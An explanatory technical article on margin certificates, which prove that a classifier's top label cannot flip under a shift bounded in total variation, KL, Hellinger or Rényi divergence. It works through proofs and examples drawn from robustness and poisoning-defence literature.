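# Margin guarantees that a classifier's top label survives a bounded distribution shift

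## Label probabilities, total variation and the kinds of shift

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might sort film reviews into positive, neutral and negative, or images into safe and unsafe. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the most probable one. Rewording the instructions, running the model on different hardware or adding a little noise to an image can shift these probabilities, sometimes enough to change the output.

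Margin guarantees are theorems showing that, for particular inputs, a bounded distribution shift cannot change a classifier's top label. Roughly, the top label stays the same if its probability is far enough ahead of the others and the shift can change the probabilities only by a limited amount.

### The label distribution and the gap

A review classifier might give a review a probability of 0.6 for "positive", 0.3 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "negative". These three probabilities are its label distribution for that review. The top label is "positive", the runner-up is "neutral", and the gap, which is the difference between their probabilities, is 0.3. Many papers call the gap the margin. A flip is a change of the top label between two situations, and a certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change within a stated bound can cause a flip.

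Neural networks do not produce probabilities directly. The last layer gives each label a raw score called a logit, which can be any real number, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The logit gap is the difference between the top two logits, here about 0.69, which is also the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. With only two labels, this is the logarithm of the odds, which is the older statistical meaning of "logit". Two predictions can have the same logit gap but different probability gaps. In both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the top label is twice as probable as the runner-up, so the logit gap is about 0.69, but the probability gaps are 0.3 and 0.25.

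Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that when the logits change, the softmax probabilities change by at most half as much, with both changes measured in the same standard ℓp norm. For example, if no logit moves by more than 0.2, no probability moves by more than 0.1. Earlier work had usually assumed a factor of one. The actual change is often much smaller than the bound, because a label's probability is most sensitive when it is near one half, and at 0.99 it barely responds to modest changes in the logits.

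A language model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tokens (words and word fragments), so getting a label distribution from it takes an extra step. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used the simplest method in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. They took the first output token's logits for the two labels, "unsafe" and "safe", and applied softmax to only that pair.

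Longer labels make this harder because the first token may not separate them. "Very positive" and "very negative", for example, may begin with the same token. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, arranged the permitted labels in a tree of tokens and read the model's probabilities along each branch. They tried several ways of combining these probabilities: adding up the log-probabilities, correcting the total for label length, or renormalizing at every fork and multiplying. Each method yields a full label distribution, but the distributions may differ. Across eleven open models and five datasets with 3 to 151 labels each, the choice of method rarely made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

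The method of reading label probabilities from a model can make a large difference to the gap, though. One tested alternative is to sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 and count them. For one-token labels, that temperature doubles every logit before softmax, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into roughly (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The gap nearly doubles, from 0.3 to 0.59, although the model is the same. The gap therefore depends on both the model and the readout, so comparing gaps across different readouts makes little sense.

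### Total variation distance

Suppose some change moves the example from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). A standard measure of the size of that move is total variation distance (TV). Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, defines it as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any set of labels, such as "neutral or negative". With three labels there are six events worth checking:

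| Event | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| neutral | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| negative | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| positive or neutral | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| positive or negative | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| neutral or negative | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The largest difference is 0.10, so the TV is 0.10. The second definition is quicker to compute because it only requires halving the sum of the absolute differences for the individual labels. It gives the same value, (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10.

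The two forms always agree, and the University of Washington lecture notes *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025) contain a short proof. It starts with the set of all labels whose probability fell. No event has a larger difference than this set, because removing one of its labels or adding another cannot increase the difference. Both distributions sum to one, so the remaining labels gained exactly what this set lost. The sum of absolute differences counts that amount twice, so halving the sum gives the largest difference.

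TV lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality. If a new prompt moves the label distribution by 0.05 and a switch of hardware then moves it by 0.04, the final distribution is at most 0.09 from the original. As Canonne points out, not every popular measure obeys the triangle inequality. Kullback-Leibler divergence, for instance, does not.

Total variation (TV) can also be understood more intuitively through a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick the "before" or the "after" distribution, draws one label from it and asks a guesser to name the source from that label. Blind guessing succeeds half the time. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) gives the standard upper bound of (1 + TV)/2 on the success rate of any strategy, which is 55% in the example. The guesser reaches this bound by naming "before" on seeing "positive" and "after" on seeing anything else, which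 is right 60% of the time when the label came from "before" and 50% of the time when it came from "after".

Canonne proves that nobody can do better. A fixed strategy is a set of labels on which the guesser says "after". Its two error rates add up to one minus the difference in probability that the two distributions give to that set. This difference is at most the TV, so the errors add up to at least 1 − TV (here 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9). A randomized strategy is a mixture of fixed ones, so it cannot beat the best of them.

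### Two places to measure it

So far the distance has been between two label distributions at the model's output. This is the most direct place to measure, but finding the TV exactly requires running the model in both situations, which already shows whether the label flipped. A guarantee in advance needs a bound on the TV that can be found without comparing the two outputs.

The alternative is to measure total variation (TV) at the input, which works when the model receives random inputs, such as an image plus random noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) uses the TV between two distributions of noisy images, one centered on the original image and one centered on the altered version. The label distribution here is how often the classifier outputs each label as the noise varies.

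What connects the two places is the data-processing inequality: applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the TV between them. For a classifier f and random inputs X and X′, the proof takes two lines:

1. Pick any set A of labels, and let S be the set of all inputs to which f gives a label in A.
2. Then P(f(X) ∈ A) − P(f(X′) ∈ A) = P(X ∈ S) − P(X′ ∈ S) ≤ TV(X, X′).

Since A was arbitrary, the TV between the two label distributions is at most the TV between the two input distributions. If the classifier is randomized, the same argument works for each fixed outcome of its randomness, and averaging over the outcomes preserves the bound.

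This argument holds for any classifier f. The set S may be very complicated for a large neural network, but the argument doesn't require finding it. Suppose someone adds independent noise to every pixel of an image, drawn uniformly between −64 and +64, and then brightens one pixel by 8. The total variation distance between the two distributions of noisy images is 8/128, or 0.0625, by a formula in Blum and colleagues' paper. Brightening the pixel can therefore change the frequency of any label by at most 6.25 percentage points, whichever classifier is used. Randomized smoothing, a method for certifying image classifiers, uses this kind of reasoning.

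Because the bound has to hold for every classifier, including the most fragile, a well-behaved classifier's label probabilities may change far less than the bound allows. The noise is essential because without it, the original and altered images are two distinct points, the TV between them is 1, and the inequality permits any change.

### Five kinds of shift

The most studied shift is an altered input. In the usual version, an attacker trying to change the top label may alter every pixel of an image slightly, for example by up to 8 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

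A second kind of shift rewords the prompt and leaves the input unchanged. Weng and colleagues wrote 15 versions of an instruction to judge whether an input is safe, keeping the task, the labels and the position of the answer the same. They tested these on seven vision-language models and two benchmarks. The standard deviation of an input's probability of "unsafe" across the 15 versions averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. These are large variations in TV, because with two labels the TV between two label distributions is the difference between their probabilities of "unsafe".

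Another kind of shift comes from changed arithmetic or compression, while the text, the prompt and the trained model stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and the order can depend on how many requests the system processes together. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes the rounding coarser. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers to measure such effects, for example by switching a model from full precision to bf16, a shorter number format.

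This kind of shift can be hard to tell apart from the first. Systems often pad short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In some models, padding on the left gives every real token a new position number, so the network receives a different input even though the text is identical. Kasa and colleagues therefore treat padding separately from purely numerical changes.

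Changing the population of inputs is a different problem because the label distribution for any given image stays the same, so no individual label flips. The mix of images changes, and with it the rates an operator cares about. In one test, Weng and colleagues set thresholds on one benchmark so that each scoring method would flag at most 5% of safe inputs. On a second benchmark, the average rate across models exceeded 5% for all five methods they compared. The TV between two populations limits how far an error rate over the whole population can move, but that TV is usually an assumption. Canonne notes that for continuous data, testing closeness in TV from samples is impossible without further assumptions about the distributions.

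The last kind of shift is a change to the training data, as when someone tampers with 1% of the examples before training. The University of Washington notes relate tampering to TV by pairing draws from two distributions. If the TV between them is 0.01, one draw from each can be paired so that the two agree 99% of the time. A training set drawn from one distribution therefore looks like a set from the other with about 1% of its examples replaced.

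This does not give a useful guarantee by itself, because a model depends on the whole training set. With 1,000 examples, the chance that every pair agrees is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The resulting bound on the TV between the two whole training sets is almost 1, so applying the data-processing inequality to the training procedure rules out almost nothing. Retrained models also disagree in practice. Kasa and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting labels to the same input.

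### A stable label can still be wrong

None of the definitions above involves the true label. If a classifier confidently calls a negative review positive, its gap is wide, and a certificate applies to that wrong label just as it would to a correct one. A classifier that outputs "positive" for everything keeps its label under any shift but is useless. To guard against this, Kasa and colleagues dropped 22 of their 180 models, the ones that failed to beat random guessing by a relative margin of 15%.

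A wide gap is some evidence that a label is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model and on how its confidence is obtained. Cook and Song measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (chance is 50%). Methods that read the label probabilities from the logits averaged 74% to 77%. Asking the model to state its confidence, or sampling repeatedly, gave 57% to 66%.

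The size of the gap can also be misleading. For each pairing of model and benchmark, Weng and colleagues found that the prompt whose probabilities were of middling quality had an average confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above its accuracy. With two labels, the gap is twice the confidence minus one, so the average gap was about 35 to 67 points wider than the accuracy justified. A certificate computed from such a gap is still a valid guarantee of stability, but it is very little evidence that the model is right.

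A stable label also doesn't guarantee stable probabilities. Kasa and colleagues found that settings which changed almost no labels could still shift class probabilities by tens of percentage points. This matters wherever software acts on the probability itself. Suppose a system publishes a review automatically only if the probability of "positive" is at least 0.55. If the class probabilities change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), with "positive" listed first, the top label stays "positive", but the system holds the review back instead of publishing it.

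## The basic guarantee and its proof

Let p be a classifier's label distribution before some change and q its label distribution afterwards. Call the top label under p w, and call its gap m. The basic guarantee compares this gap with the total variation distance (TV) between p and q:

If m > 2 · TV(p, q), then w is also the top label under q.

For the review with label distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gap is 0.3, so no shift with a TV below 0.15 can change the top label. The shift to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), with a TV of 0.10, is within that limit, and so is the earlier combination of a new prompt and a hardware switch, with a TV of at most 0.09.

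### The proof

Blum and colleagues proved the theorem for images with random noise, and Kasa and colleagues proved it for text classifiers running under different conditions. Both use the same argument:

1. A single label is an event, so no label's probability changes by more than the TV.
2. The top label can therefore lose at most that much: q(w) ≥ p(w) − TV.
3. Any other label j can gain at most that much: q(j) ≤ p(j) + TV.
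4. Subtracting the third line from the second gives q(w) − q(j) ≥ p(w) − p(j) − 2 · TV.
5. The difference p(w) − p(j) is at least m, so the right-hand side is at least m − 2 · TV. If m > 2 · TV, this is positive, and w is still ahead of every other label.

The last step also gives a lower bound on the remaining gap. For the shift to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), this bound is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The actual gap is 0.15, because the runner-up gained only half of what the top label lost.

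Nothing in the proof depends on how the classifier works, or even on there being a classifier. *Fast-dLLM++* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models, has the same theorem with combinations of words in place of labels. An older result also contains it as a special case. Lecuyer and colleagues borrowed tools from differential privacy, the study of how to limit what published results reveal about any one person. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), they allowed the probability of any event to grow by a factor of e^ε plus an additional amount δ. Their condition for a stable top label is

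p(w) > e^(2ε) · p(runner-up) + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

With ε set to zero, δ is simply a bound on the TV, and the condition becomes a gap of more than 2δ.

### Why the factor is two

Moving probability from the top label to the runner-up shrinks the gap between them by twice the amount moved, because one label falls while the other rises. For example, moving 0.15 from "positive" to "neutral" turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The two labels are now tied, and the total variation (TV) distance between the two distributions is 0.15, half the original gap of 0.3. Moving 0.16 gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.1), which makes "neutral" the top label.

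The same construction works for every label distribution. Moving slightly more than m/2 from the top label to the runner-up always flips the label, and the top label always has enough probability to move because m is never larger than p(w). A theorem with a smaller factor would therefore be false. For example, a factor of 1.9 would certify the review against a shift with a TV of 0.155, since 1.9 × 0.155 is just under 0.3. But moving 0.155 from "positive" to "neutral" gives (0.445, 0.455, 0.10), which flips the label.

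This only shows that the factor is the best possible when the TV distance and the gap are all we know. With more information about where the probability moves, a smaller gap can be enough.

### Ties

The gap has to be strictly greater than 2 · TV because equality allows a tie. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the output depends on how the software breaks the tie. Kasa and colleagues point out that equality does not always produce a tie. Moving 0.15 from "positive" to "negative" instead of "neutral" gives (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), which has the same TV but leaves "positive" ahead by 0.15.

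Exact ties are unusual among probabilities with many decimal places, but they are common when the label distribution is a count of votes. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used votes to protect a classifier against tampering with its training data. Their method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and outputs the label with the most votes. Each training example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so adding or removing an example affects only one part and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Ties go to the label that comes first in the list of labels.

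Suppose 100 such classifiers cast 60 votes for "positive", 30 for "neutral" and 10 for "negative". Each changed vote shifts the label distribution by 0.01 in TV, so the basic theorem certifies the result against 14 changed votes. A fifteenth could produce a 45–45 tie. Levine and Feizi's version of the theorem includes the tie-breaking rule, so it certifies the result against 15 changes if "positive" comes before "neutral" in the list and 14 if it comes after.

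Ties can matter in theoretical work too. Blum and colleagues' proof of a converse for noise distributions uses a counterexample in which a classifier's two labels each end up with probability exactly one half and the tie-breaking rule picks the other label.

### Checking the theorem on observed flips

The contrapositive of the theorem is that a label can flip only if m ≤ 2 · TV, meaning the original gap is at most twice the shift.

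If the gap and the TV are computed from the same two label distributions, the inequality must hold for every flip. A violation would mean a mistake in the measurement, such as listing the labels in a different order in the two runs or taking the probabilities from one run and the flips from another. Kasa and colleagues checked 375 flips and found that all of them satisfied the inequality, and they rightly describe this result as a consistency check. Finding no violations is some evidence against such mistakes, but no evidence that the inequality can predict which labels will flip.

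Many inputs can satisfy the inequality without flipping. If the review's label distribution changes from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the TV is 0.2. The original gap of 0.3 is less than twice that, but the change has widened the lead of "positive" to 0.7. A real test of prediction would have to flag inputs before the second run, using a bound on the TV or an estimate of it, and then count the flips among both the flagged and the unflagged inputs. Unflagged inputs can flip if the estimate of the TV is too low.

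### When TV overstates the danger

The proof allows for the worst case, in which the top label loses probability equal to the full TV and one other label gains all of it. Many shifts are far from this case. TV includes changes in every label's probability, while a flip depends only on the probabilities of the top label and the label that overtakes it.

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into ten topics. For one article, the top topic has probability 0.40, the runner-up has 0.20, and the other eight have 0.05 each. A shift then lowers four of those eight probabilities to zero and raises the other four to 0.10. The total variation distance is 0.20, so the theorem requires a gap of more than 0.40, but the gap is only 0.20. The top label still survives, because the top two probabilities haven't changed and none of the others exceeds 0.10.

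The exact condition for w to stay ahead of a rival j is that the top label's loss plus the rival's gain is less than the original difference between them:

[p(w) − q(w)] + [q(j) − p(j)] < p(w) − p(j)

In the news example, the left-hand side is 0 for the runner-up and at most 0.05 for any minor topic, while the right-hand sides are 0.20 and 0.35.

Checking this exactly requires both label distributions, but bounds are enough for a guarantee. If the top label can lose at most a in probability and no other label can gain more than b, then a gap of more than a + b guarantees that the top label stays the same. The basic theorem is the case where a and b both equal the TV. If we can show that a change barely affects the top label's probability, so that a is close to zero, the required gap falls by about half.

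Two changes to the votes can have the same total variation distance but reduce the top label's lead over a rival by different amounts. In *Run-Off Election* (2023), another defense against tampering with training data, moving one vote from the top label to the rival reduces the lead by two, but moving it to a third label reduces the lead by only one.

### Using only the top label's probability

When the runner-up's probability is unknown or hard to estimate, a simpler condition uses only the top label's probability. If p(w) − TV > 1/2, the label cannot flip, because the top label still has more than half of the total probability after the shift, so no other label can match it.

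With two labels, the simpler condition is equivalent to the basic theorem, because the gap is 2 · p(w) − 1. With three or more, it is stricter than necessary. For the review, it guarantees the label only for a TV below 0.10, while the basic theorem guarantees it for any TV below 0.15. The difference is larger when the remaining probability is spread over many labels. A top label with a probability of 0.45 gets no guarantee from the simpler condition, even if every rival is below 0.05.

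Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, compared two ways of estimating these probabilities from samples. The first estimates a lower bound for the label of interest and assumes that each rival could have all of the remaining probability. They note that this can make the certificate smaller than necessary, so the second estimates an upper bound for each rival separately.

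The same argument works for thresholds other than one half. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that a probability stays above a threshold if it exceeds that threshold by more than the size of the shift. The rule also covers software that acts on the probability itself, such as the system that publishes a review only if "positive" reaches 0.55. A review at 0.6 will still be published after any shift with a TV of up to 0.05, which is a third of the shift that its top label can withstand.

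### Keeping a label in the top k

If a search engine or recommender system shows its k most probable labels, it matters only that a certain label stays among them. Jia and colleagues proved guarantees of this kind for images with Gaussian noise, and their reasoning also applies to total variation (TV) distance.

A label can drop out of the top k only if at least k other labels catch up with it. If we rank the other labels by their probability before the change, only k − 1 are above the kth, so at least one that catches up must be the kth or lower. By the same argument as before, this is impossible if the original label led the kth by more than 2 · TV before the change. Setting k to 1 gives the basic theorem.

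This rule can be improved, because k rivals have to share whatever probability they gain. Suppose the label distribution is (0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10), and the first label has to stay in the top two. It leads the second-ranked rival by 0.15, so the simple rule covers only a TV below 0.075, which is no better than the guarantee for staying in first place. But to push the label out of the top two, both of the stronger rivals would have to catch up with it. Two labels together are also an event, so their combined gain is at most the TV. This gives two bounds:

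- The average probability of the two rivals is at most 0.25 + TV/2.
- The first label's probability is at least 0.40 − TV.

The first label therefore stays ahead of at least one of the two whenever 0.15 > 1.5 · TV, that is, whenever TV < 0.10. Any pair that includes the fourth label starts further behind. The 0.10 limit is exact, because moving 0.05 from the first label to each of the two rivals produces a three-way tie at 0.30.

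Jia and colleagues take the k strongest rivals, average over the weakest one of them, the weakest two, and so on up to all k, and use whichever average gives the best guarantee. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) also compares a label with sets of k rivals, but for attacks that change a limited number of pixels.

### The need for a bound in advance

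Anyone who can calculate the exact TV already knows both top labels and needs no theorem, so these guarantees are useful only when someone has a number B and a proof that no allowed change can produce a TV greater than B. One run of the model can then certify its top label, because if the gap is more than 2B, no allowed change can alter that label. Kasa and colleagues make the same point about reduced-precision arithmetic, noting that a system would need a bound for that particular change before it could accept a fast result without checking it.

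The largest TV seen in past tests does not bound the next shift, because the next input may move further. *EDIT* (Hsieh, Wang and Kung, 2025) faces this problem with diffusion language models, which write a text by refining it over many steps. Its method stops early once the last few steps have changed very little. At each step, it scores how well each token written so far matches a pattern saved from training, and turns the scores into a distribution over those tokens. One theorem in the paper uses the half-gap rule to show that the top token in this distribution has stayed the same throughout the last few steps. But those steps have already happened, so the program could compare their top tokens directly.

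To cover future steps, Hsieh and colleagues assume that the changes shrink by at least a fixed factor at each step. They estimate this factor from validation data, so the guarantee depends on whether the estimate holds for new inputs. They report that 72.3% of early stops met a calibrated version of the condition. However, their listed benchmark settings limit the TV over the last few steps only to 0.67 or more, and half a gap can't exceed 0.5. Those settings can't satisfy the condition, so the 72.3% presumably comes from stricter settings or from the measured changes. Even where the condition holds, it protects the ranking of tokens by their match with the saved pattern, not the model's final answer.

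In *Fast-dLLM++*, the second distribution is unknown. The paper deals with language models that fill in several blanks at once. Such a model gives separate probabilities for each blank, and multiplying them gives the probability of each combination of words as if the blanks were independent. The true probabilities may differ, since the right word for one blank often depends on the word in another. If the TV between the two distributions were small enough, the basic theorem would show that they have the same most probable combination. But there is no bound on that TV, so the method does not use the theorem.

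The guarantee needs only the separate probabilities for each blank. If the best words for two blanks have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are right is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Any other pair differs in at least one word, so its probability is at most 0.2. The pair of best words is therefore the most probable, however strongly the blanks depend on each other.

We can bound the TV by adding noise with a known distribution, by using a voting scheme in which one poisoned training example changes at most one vote, or by limiting how much the logits change. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) proves that if each logit moves by at most ε, the TV is at most ε/2. In the earlier example of a noisy image with one brightened pixel, the TV was 0.0625, so if the gap on the original image is more than 0.125, we know the top label can't change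 without running the classifier on the brightened image.

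## Versions for other measures of change

The basic guarantee needs a bound on total variation (TV), but the available bound is often on some other measure of change.

One reason is that adding up many small changes in TV can give a loose bound. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and a shift raises the chance of heads from 0.50 to 0.51. The TV for each toss is 0.01, so the sum over all tosses is 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence for each toss is about 0.0002, and KL adds up exactly over independent parts, so the total is 0.02. Pinsker's inequality, explained below, converts this to a TV of at most 0.10.

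Another measure may also be easier to calculate. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) protect a classifier against tampering by training it on random samples of the data with noise added. There are far too many possible samples to go through one by one, so they group similar cases, bound the divergence for each group and combine the bounds.

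Sometimes an operator has agreed to limit a different measure of change. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, propose written limits on how far a program that runs a language model may drift from a reference program, including a limit of 0.002 on the mean KL divergence.

### Three more measures

Let p again be the original label distribution and q the changed one. The KL divergence of q from p is

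KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

KL(q‖p) is the average of the log-ratio ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) over labels drawn from q. When the review's distribution changes from p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to q = (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), KL(q‖p) is about 0.0236 and KL(p‖q) is about 0.0226. The two values are close here, but they can be very different, and either can be infinite if one distribution gives zero probability to a label that the other allows.

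Squared Hellinger distance is one minus the overlap of the two distributions:

H² = 1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no label in common. In the example, H² is about 0.0058. (Some authors leave out a factor of one half, which doubles all the values.)

Rényi divergence is a whole family of measures, one for each order α:

D_α(q‖p) = ln(Σᵢ qᵢ^α pᵢ^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

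As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL(q‖p). Higher orders give more weight to labels whose probability has grown by a large factor. In the example, the divergence of order 2 is about 0.049. As the order goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio q/p, which here is ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.41. Like KL, Rényi divergence adds up over independent parts.

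All three measures obey the data-processing inequality, so a bound on the divergence between two distributions of noisy inputs also applies to the label distributions.

### Converting to total variation

The quickest way to use a bound on KL is to convert it into a bound on TV. Pinsker's inequality does this:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If KL is less than m²/2, where m is the gap, then TV is less than m/2 and the basic guarantee applies. *Fast-dLLM++* states this rule as a corollary of its TV theorem. The review has a gap of 0.3, so its label is safe if KL is below 0.045. The rule works for either direction of KL because TV is symmetric.

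For squared Hellinger distance, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives TV ≤ √(1 − overlap²). The label is therefore safe if

H² < 1 − √(1 − m²/4)

which is about 0.0113 for the review.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), also converts KL into a bound on TV. It follows from the Hellinger bound, because the squared overlap is at least e^(−KL). It is tighter than Pinsker's bound once KL exceeds about 1.59, and it stays below 1 for every finite KL, whereas Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at a KL of 2 and is uninformative from there on.

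The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality never helps certify a top label through the basic guarantee. A gap is at most 1, so the guarantee needs a TV distance below 0.5. In that range, Pinsker's inequality always allows a larger KL divergence than Bretagnolle-Huber does. With a gap of 1, for example, Pinsker allows a KL divergence of up to 0.5, while Bretagnolle-Huber allows only 0.29.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality can give a stronger guarantee than Pinsker's when software compares a single probability with a low threshold. Suppose a filter blocks a message whenever the probability of "unsafe" is above 0.05, and for one message that probability is 0.99. The message stays blocked for any TV below 0.94. Bretagnolle-Huber guarantees this for a KL of up to 2.15, while Pinsker guarantees it only up to 1.77.

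### Finding the nearest tie

Converting a KL bound to TV loses some information because it combines the worst case for the conversion with the worst case for the basic guarantee, and a single shift usually can't be both. Directly finding the smallest KL at which the top label can lose its lead gives a better threshold.

Call the top label A and the runner-up B. The nearest distribution in which they tie, as measured by KL(q‖p), gives both labels the geometric mean √(p_A p_B), leaves the other labels unchanged, and then divides everything by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Here

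Z = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A p_B) = 1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²

For the review, Z is about 0.949 and the nearest tie is about (0.447, 0.447, 0.105). Calling this tied distribution r, the proof that nothing closer can flip the label is short:

1. Writing out the logarithms gives KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖r) − ln Z + ½(q_B − q_A) · ln(p_A/p_B).
2. KL(q‖r) is never negative.
3. If B has caught up with A, then q_B − q_A is not negative, and neither is the last term, because p_A is larger than p_B.
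4. KL(q‖p) is therefore at least −ln Z.

So the top label cannot change if

KL(q‖p) < −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

The same argument applies to every other rival label. Their probabilities are no higher than the runner-up's, so their thresholds are no lower. For the review, the threshold is about 0.053, compared with 0.045 from Pinsker's inequality.

For KL(p‖q), the nearest tie gives both labels their ordinary average, which is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) for the review. Calling this distribution s, a similar calculation gives

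KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖s) + KL(s‖q) + (m/2) · ln(q_B/q_A)

Once B has caught up, the last two terms can't be negative, so the threshold is KL(p‖s):

p_A ln(2p_A/(p_A + p_B)) + p_B ln(2p_B/(p_A + p_B))

This is about 0.051 for the review.

For squared Hellinger distance, the largest possible overlap between p and a tied distribution gives a threshold of 1 − √(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²/2). This threshold is about 0.0130, while the bound through TV gives 0.0113.

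These improvements are modest but grow with the classifier's confidence. For two labels with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, Pinsker's inequality guarantees the top label up to a KL of 0.48 in either direction. The exact threshold is 1.61 for KL(q‖p) and 0.64 for KL(p‖q), so the direction of a bound matters. The threshold for KL(p‖q) never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the threshold for KL(q‖p) grows without limit as the runner-up's probability approaches zero.

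The thresholds are exact, meaning that no larger value would be safe for every shift. A shift above the threshold may still leave the top label unchanged. In the earlier news example, where only the minor topics changed, KL(q‖p) is 0.28, about eight times the threshold of 0.035, but the top label did not come close to changing.

A limit on the mean KL is also weaker than a limit for each input. Wu and Xu's limit of 0.002 applies to an average over prompts, with the reference program's distribution as p. Up to 3.9% of prompts could still reach the review's threshold of 0.051, so the limit doesn't certify any single prompt.

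Rose and Oprea use a general version of the nearest-tie argument, which they credit to Dvijotham and colleagues. It covers all f-divergences, including TV, KL and squared Hellinger distance. These have the form Σᵢ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The method merges all labels except the top two into one, leaving three probabilities, then numerically finds the smallest lead the top label can have over the runner-up within the allowed divergence. If that lead is not negative, the runner-up can at most tie. The method also accepts limits on several divergences at once. *CRFL* (2021) applies the same approach to noise in a model's parameters instead of its inputs, and derives a closed-form certificate for KL.

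### Rényi divergence and the choice of order

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, found the exact threshold for every Rényi order above 1. The top label cannot change if

D_α(q‖p) < −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)

where M is a generalized mean of the top two probabilities:

M = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α))

As α approaches 1, M approaches the geometric mean √(p_A p_B), and the condition becomes the one for KL(q‖p). At α = 2, M is the harmonic mean. As α goes to infinity, M approaches the smaller of the two probabilities, and the threshold approaches −ln(1 − m), which depends only on the gap.

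The other nearest ties also use a mean of the top two probabilities, as these values for the review show:

| Measure | Mean of 0.6 and 0.3 | Nearest tie | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q) | 0.450 (arithmetic) | (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) | 0.051 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.437 (square of the average root) | (0.449, 0.449, 0.103) | 0.0130 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.424 (geometric) | (0.447, 0.447, 0.105) | 0.053 |
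| Rényi, order 2 | 0.400 (harmonic) | (0.444, 0.444, 0.111) | 0.105 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.300 (minimum) | (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) | 0.357 |

Divergences grow with the order, so a higher threshold in this table does not mean a stronger guarantee. For example, the shift to (0.5, 0.35, 0.15) passes at order 2, where its divergence is 0.049 and the threshold is 0.105, but fails at infinite order, where its divergence is 0.41 and the threshold is 0.357. The label is safe if the shift passes at any one order, so it makes sense to try many and keep the best. Li and colleagues do this for images with Gaussian noise, where the divergence has a simple formula at every order.

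The order of p and q matters here too. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates the lemma with p and q swapped, and in that form it is false. For the tie at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), D₂(p‖q) is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, which is below the supposed threshold of 0.105. Moving slightly more probability to "neutral" flips the label but keeps the divergence below the threshold. The mistake does not affect the paper's results for Gaussian noise, because the Rényi divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the same in both directions.

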